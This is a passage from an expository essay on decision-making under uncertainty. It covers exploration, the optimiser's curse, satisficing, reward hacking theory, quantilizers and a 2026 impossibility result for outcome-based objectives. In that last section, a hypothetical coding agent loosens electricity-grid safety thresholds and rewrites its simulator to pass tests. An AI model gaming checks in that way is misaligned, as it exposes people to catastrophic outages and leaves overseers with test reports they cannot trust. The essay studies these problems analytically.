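E[Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …] ≤ (E[highest reward] − E[lowest reward]) × γ/(1 − γ).

At any step, the agent could stop learning and keep repeating the option that looks best now. Giving up reward is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the reward she expects later, and that increase is limited. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, she gives up at most 9 units of reward in total.

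The limit can't be lowered in general. In one of the paper's examples, with numbers filled in, a person chooses among 100 boxes. One gives a reward of 1 every time she picks it, and the others give nothing. She never sees the rewards, so picking a box without knowing which is the right one is worth 0.01 per step on average. Waiting earns nothing, but as long as she has never picked a box, each step of waiting has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the right one. With these odds, waiting is optimal, and she gives up 8.91 on average.

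Because the discounted total is finite, a discounted maximiser eventually settles on one option for good, provided the options' average payoffs differ. That option need not be the best. Like AIXI, she may stop exploring after bad luck, because she expects to lose more reward by trying again than she would gain. Her policy therefore fails Lai and Robbins's condition, and a good exploration rule has lower regret over an endless future. But no rule has a higher expected discounted reward under her prior.

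### Seeking information instead of reward

Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, compared reward maximisation with a strategy that ignores reward and seeks only information. In their simulations, a forager has to work out which of two patches is currently the good one. At each of ten steps, it can either make an observation, which points to the right patch 75% of the time, or commit to a patch. With probability q, committing to the right patch brings a reward of 100 and committing to the wrong one brings a penalty of 100. Otherwise, these outcomes are swapped. After each commitment, the good patch changes with probability ε.

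Both strategies updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule and planned ahead with Bellman's equation. The only difference was that one maximised total reward and the other maximised the reduction in uncertainty about the patches. Barendregt and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of q and ε.

The reward maximiser tended to earn more on average, by about 25% to 33% of the reward for a correct response. The gap almost disappeared when feedback was unreliable, and when conditions led both strategies to commit at every step. But the information seeker's rewards varied less. Barendregt and colleagues divided each strategy's average reward by the standard deviation of its rewards, and the information seeker scored higher across a broad range of conditions.

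This result is useful for an animal that would starve after one bad season, but the ratio is flawed as a general standard. A forager that earned 1 in every run would score higher than one that earned either 100 or 102, because its earnings wouldn't vary. The comparison also doesn't show that seeking information is the best way to reduce risk, since the reward maximiser wasn't trying to reduce it. A strategy that maximised a reward with a penalty for starving might have done better than both.

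The information seeker also earned a higher average reward than the reward maximiser when the strategies ignored the future and either the environment was very changeable or the feedback was very unreliable. In those conditions, the reward maximiser committed at every step and never observed. Like the player who abandoned B, it was maximising the next reward, while Barendregt and colleagues scored it on the total.

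### The optimiser's curse

Estimates can also mislead someone who makes a single choice and has no chance to explore. Suppose ten options are equally good, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is unbiased, the highest of the ten is about 1.5 too high on average.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with 30 it is about 2. The effect can also occur when the options aren't equally good. On average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option, which averages to that option's true value. The chosen option can't be worth more than the best one, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its true value.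 *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions based on data, where an option that did well in the sample may do less well outside it.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) to their original figures uses three options with evenly spaced true values, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1.

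| Gap between neighbouring values | Average disappointment | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Because of an error in their simulation, the original paper had put the disappointment at only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to disappointment without being a bad choice. If all the options are equally good, the person choosing loses nothing by picking that one, although she may budget for money that never arrives. To show that another rule does better, we need a case where correcting the estimates changes the choice.

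Smith and Winkler's correction is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by the results. If the true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance V, and an estimate's error has variance σ², the corrected value is

m + V/(V + σ²) × (estimate − m).

This is the same kind of shrinkage as in Stein's result. If the prior is right, the average disappointment is zero, because the corrected value takes all the estimates into account. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) notes that the correction never changes the order of the options when they share a prior and every estimate is equally noisy.

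When some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking of the options can change. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. Each of the other nine labels is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and these labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, but all nine contain 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice.

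We can estimate the prior from the labels themselves, which is called empirical Bayes. The nine noisy labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of about 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves about 5 for differences in the true numbers. The correction factor is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the corrected value of the box labelled 60 is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4, so the box labelled 50 is better. Discounting the 60 was correct, but the result owed a little to luck, because nine labels are too few to estimate a variance reliably.

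Another commenter objects that the correction merely replaces one set of estimates with another. That is true, and someone who uses the correction is still maximising. She does better than someone who trusts the labels because her estimates use information about the noise. She may do worse if her prior is wrong, for instance if she assumes all boxes hold about 45 coins when one holds 500.

The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing the winner of a randomised experiment, distinguishes between estimating the value of the best option, estimating the value of the option that won, and minimising regret. A company that tests ten adverts may need to estimate the value of the winning advert for its sales forecast, and to minimise regret when deciding which advert to run.

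### The cost of looking

The player could improve her estimates by gathering more data or thinking for longer, but both take time. Simon proposed satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose offers are worth anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and each look at a new offer costs 0.02. If the best offer so far is worth t, the next one beats it with probability 1 − t, and by (1 − t)/2 on average. Another look is therefore worth its cost only if

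(1 − t)²/2 > 0.02,

or t < 0.8. Someone who takes the first offer of at least 0.8 looks at five offers on average and gets one worth 0.9, which leaves her with 0.8 after costs. Someone who looks at 50 offers and takes the best ends up with slightly less than nothing.

Here the satisficer maximises expected reward once we subtract the reward lost by searching. But a person who doesn't know how offers are distributed can't derive the 0.8 threshold, and other thresholds do worse. She would end up with 0.575 on average if she held out for 0.95, and 0.71 if she settled for 0.5.

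Working out the right level takes time too. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by ranking whole programs. A given machine can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them earns the most reward in a given environment. But knowing that a best program exists doesn't mean we can find it.

### When raising a proxy lowers the true reward

More data can reduce the noise in an estimate, but it won't help if the estimate measures the wrong thing. What people want is often too complicated to write down, so they use a proxy, a simpler reward that stands in for the true one. The inclusion argument assumed that the maximiser maximises the same quantity we judge her by, which is false when she maximises a proxy.

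Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would prefer the other two, so the proxy and the owner's true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Any set of rooms that scores higher than another on this proxy includes at least one more counted room, which makes up for the kitchen if it is left out.

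This safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Suppose it always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten. This policy scores 1.1 on the proxy and is worth 1.1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores only 1 on the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic also scores 1 on the proxy, and that tie did no harm. But adding a small chance of cleaning the bedroom makes the attic-only policy score higher than cleaning the attic and the kitchen, even though it is still worth less to the owner.

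Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every finite Markov decision process. If all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The proof is short if the robot can also choose between two policies by tossing a coin at the start.

1. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both.
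2. Take any other policy. Following the best policy with some probability α, and otherwise the worst, gives the same proxy reward as this policy. Following the best with some probability β gives the same true reward.
3. If α and β differed, we could choose a probability halfway between them. One reward would rank the resulting mixture above the policy and the other would rank it below, which would make the pair hackable.
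4. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

A second theorem covers finite sets of policies, such as all the fixed policies that don't randomise. If at least two of them behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. If we gradually change the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies, they must tie at some point. We can stop there, because a reward that only turns preferences into ties is unhackable. This doesn't work when randomised policies are allowed because, as with the robot, there is always a policy close to one of the tied pair that the proxy ranks the wrong way round against the other.

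Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we exclude policies that do poorly on the proxy, which training is unlikely to produce anyway. It holds for the set of all policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed distance of the maximum, and also for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single pair of policies in the wrong order is enough to make two rewards hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely anyone is to encounter that pair. Maximising a hackable proxy can be harmless. If the proxy values the attic at 3 and the other two rooms at 1 each, it wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. But a robot with time for everything still cleans all three, which is what its owner wants. The theorem therefore shows that we can hardly ever guarantee in advance that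 raising a proxy is safe. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does harm. Skalse and colleagues cite tests of hand-made proxies by Alexander Pan and others, in which reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

### Quantilizers

One response to an unreliable proxy is to maximise it less. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such a proposal by Jessica Taylor. Its example is a system that has the task of making money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would cause one if that were the most profitable plan.

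Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, such as how often human traders would choose each one. It ranks the plans by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), keeping their relative probabilities.

No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If D(a) is the probability of plan a under the base distribution, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) is the harm it does, which is never negative, then

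Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

Sampling from the top 1% therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 100. If one in a million of the human traders' plans causes a crash, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's plans will. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful, and even if the harmful ones all score highly on the proxy.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more proxy reward without making some plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, as *When to use quantilization* explains. Each plan can receive a probability of at most D(a)/q, so the way to get the most proxy reward is to give the highest-scoring plans their maximum until the probabilities add up to 1. A rule that exceeds the cap for some plan can't give the same guarantee, since that plan might be the only harmful one. The quantilizer therefore maximises proxy reward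 within a limit on how far it may depart from the base distribution.

The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If people cause serious harm with one plan in 1,000, a bound that allows a hundredfold increase permits a probability of up to 10%. The guarantee also doesn't protect benefits that the proxy leaves out. For example, if traders often warn customers about fraud and the proxy doesn't count this, the quantilizer might stop doing it altogether. The bound on harm would still hold if we didn't count the loss as a harm.

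Long tasks are a further difficulty for quantilizers. If a quantilizer samples from the top 1% separately at each of three steps, a sequence of three actions can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans and sampling once from the top 1% keeps the factor at 100, but the quantilizer then gains less. If plans' proxy scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million plans is about 4.9 above it. If every combination of the ten-dial lock were equally likely under the base distribution, a quantilizer making one guess from the top 1% would have at most one chance in a hundred million of opening the lock.

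### Outcome-based objectives and catastrophe

Quantilizers are worth their drawbacks only if fully maximising a proxy is dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which doing so leads to catastrophe unless the proxy contains a very large amount of information. The paper considers objectives that score only outcomes, which it calls consequentialist, not ones that score the actions themselves, such as imitating a person.

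Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when the software passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes risk a catastrophic blackout. The designers could patch either flaw once they knew about it, but there may be too many possible flaws to list in advance.

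In the model, the designer has a true reward for each outcome, between −1 and 1, and gives the agent a fixed proxy before it learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare this policy's expected true reward with two baselines. The first is the highest expected true reward a policy can achieve without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For the grid, this is roughly the value of an agent that does nothing and leaves people to run it as they do now. The second is the expected true reward from skilfully maximising a proxy unrelated to the designer's wishes, which they assume is close to 0. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold v between these baselines.

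Their main theorem says that, to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here u is the expected true reward from maximising an unrelated proxy, plus half its standard deviation. To define p, take the highest probability with which the agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the possible environments. Then p is the largest such average for any outcome.

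With v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the expression in square brackets is about 4 bits. If no single outcome can be reached with a probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. Nobody could write that much by hand, though many data sets are larger. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. They think specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is probably out of reach. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured u or p for a real system.

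The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that one blackout is bad would give the agent no evidence about whether another is. It further assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes, or probability distributions over outcomes, the agent can bring about.

A second version of the theorem relaxes the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, but different groups are still independent. The bound has the same form, but p now measures how easily the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes may be either all reachable or all unreachable. This seems doubtful for broad groups. If one group contained every outcome in which the grid keeps running as it does now, and the agent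 could always reach it by doing nothing, p would be 1 and the example above would need only 4 bits.

The theorem is an impossibility result for a world in which people's preferences have very little structure, so its relevance to actual systems depends on how much structure people's preferences really have. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce, but they note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer explicitly optimises any such objective. Whether a trained system aims at its reward is a separate question.

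They also prove that a weaker agent can do better. For any limit on how much information the proxy can contain, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a degree of optimisation that together beat the do-nothing baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The agent in this theorem is penalised for departing from those policies, much as a quantilizer stays close to its base distribution. The theorem is an existence result and doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be.

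A full-strength agent could also avoid catastrophe in this model if it treated the proxy as evidence about the true reward, as Smith and Winkler treat a noisy estimate. Suppose it has a correct prior and maximises the expected true reward, given the proxy and everything it knows about the environment. Doing nothing is one of its options, so by the inclusion argument it can't expect to do worse than the do-nothing baseline. It could also learn from the environment that people have arranged the grid to suit themselves, and a proxy fixed in advance can't take this into account. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants. But someone would have to supply the prior, and a correct prior over human preferences may be as hard to write down as the preferences.
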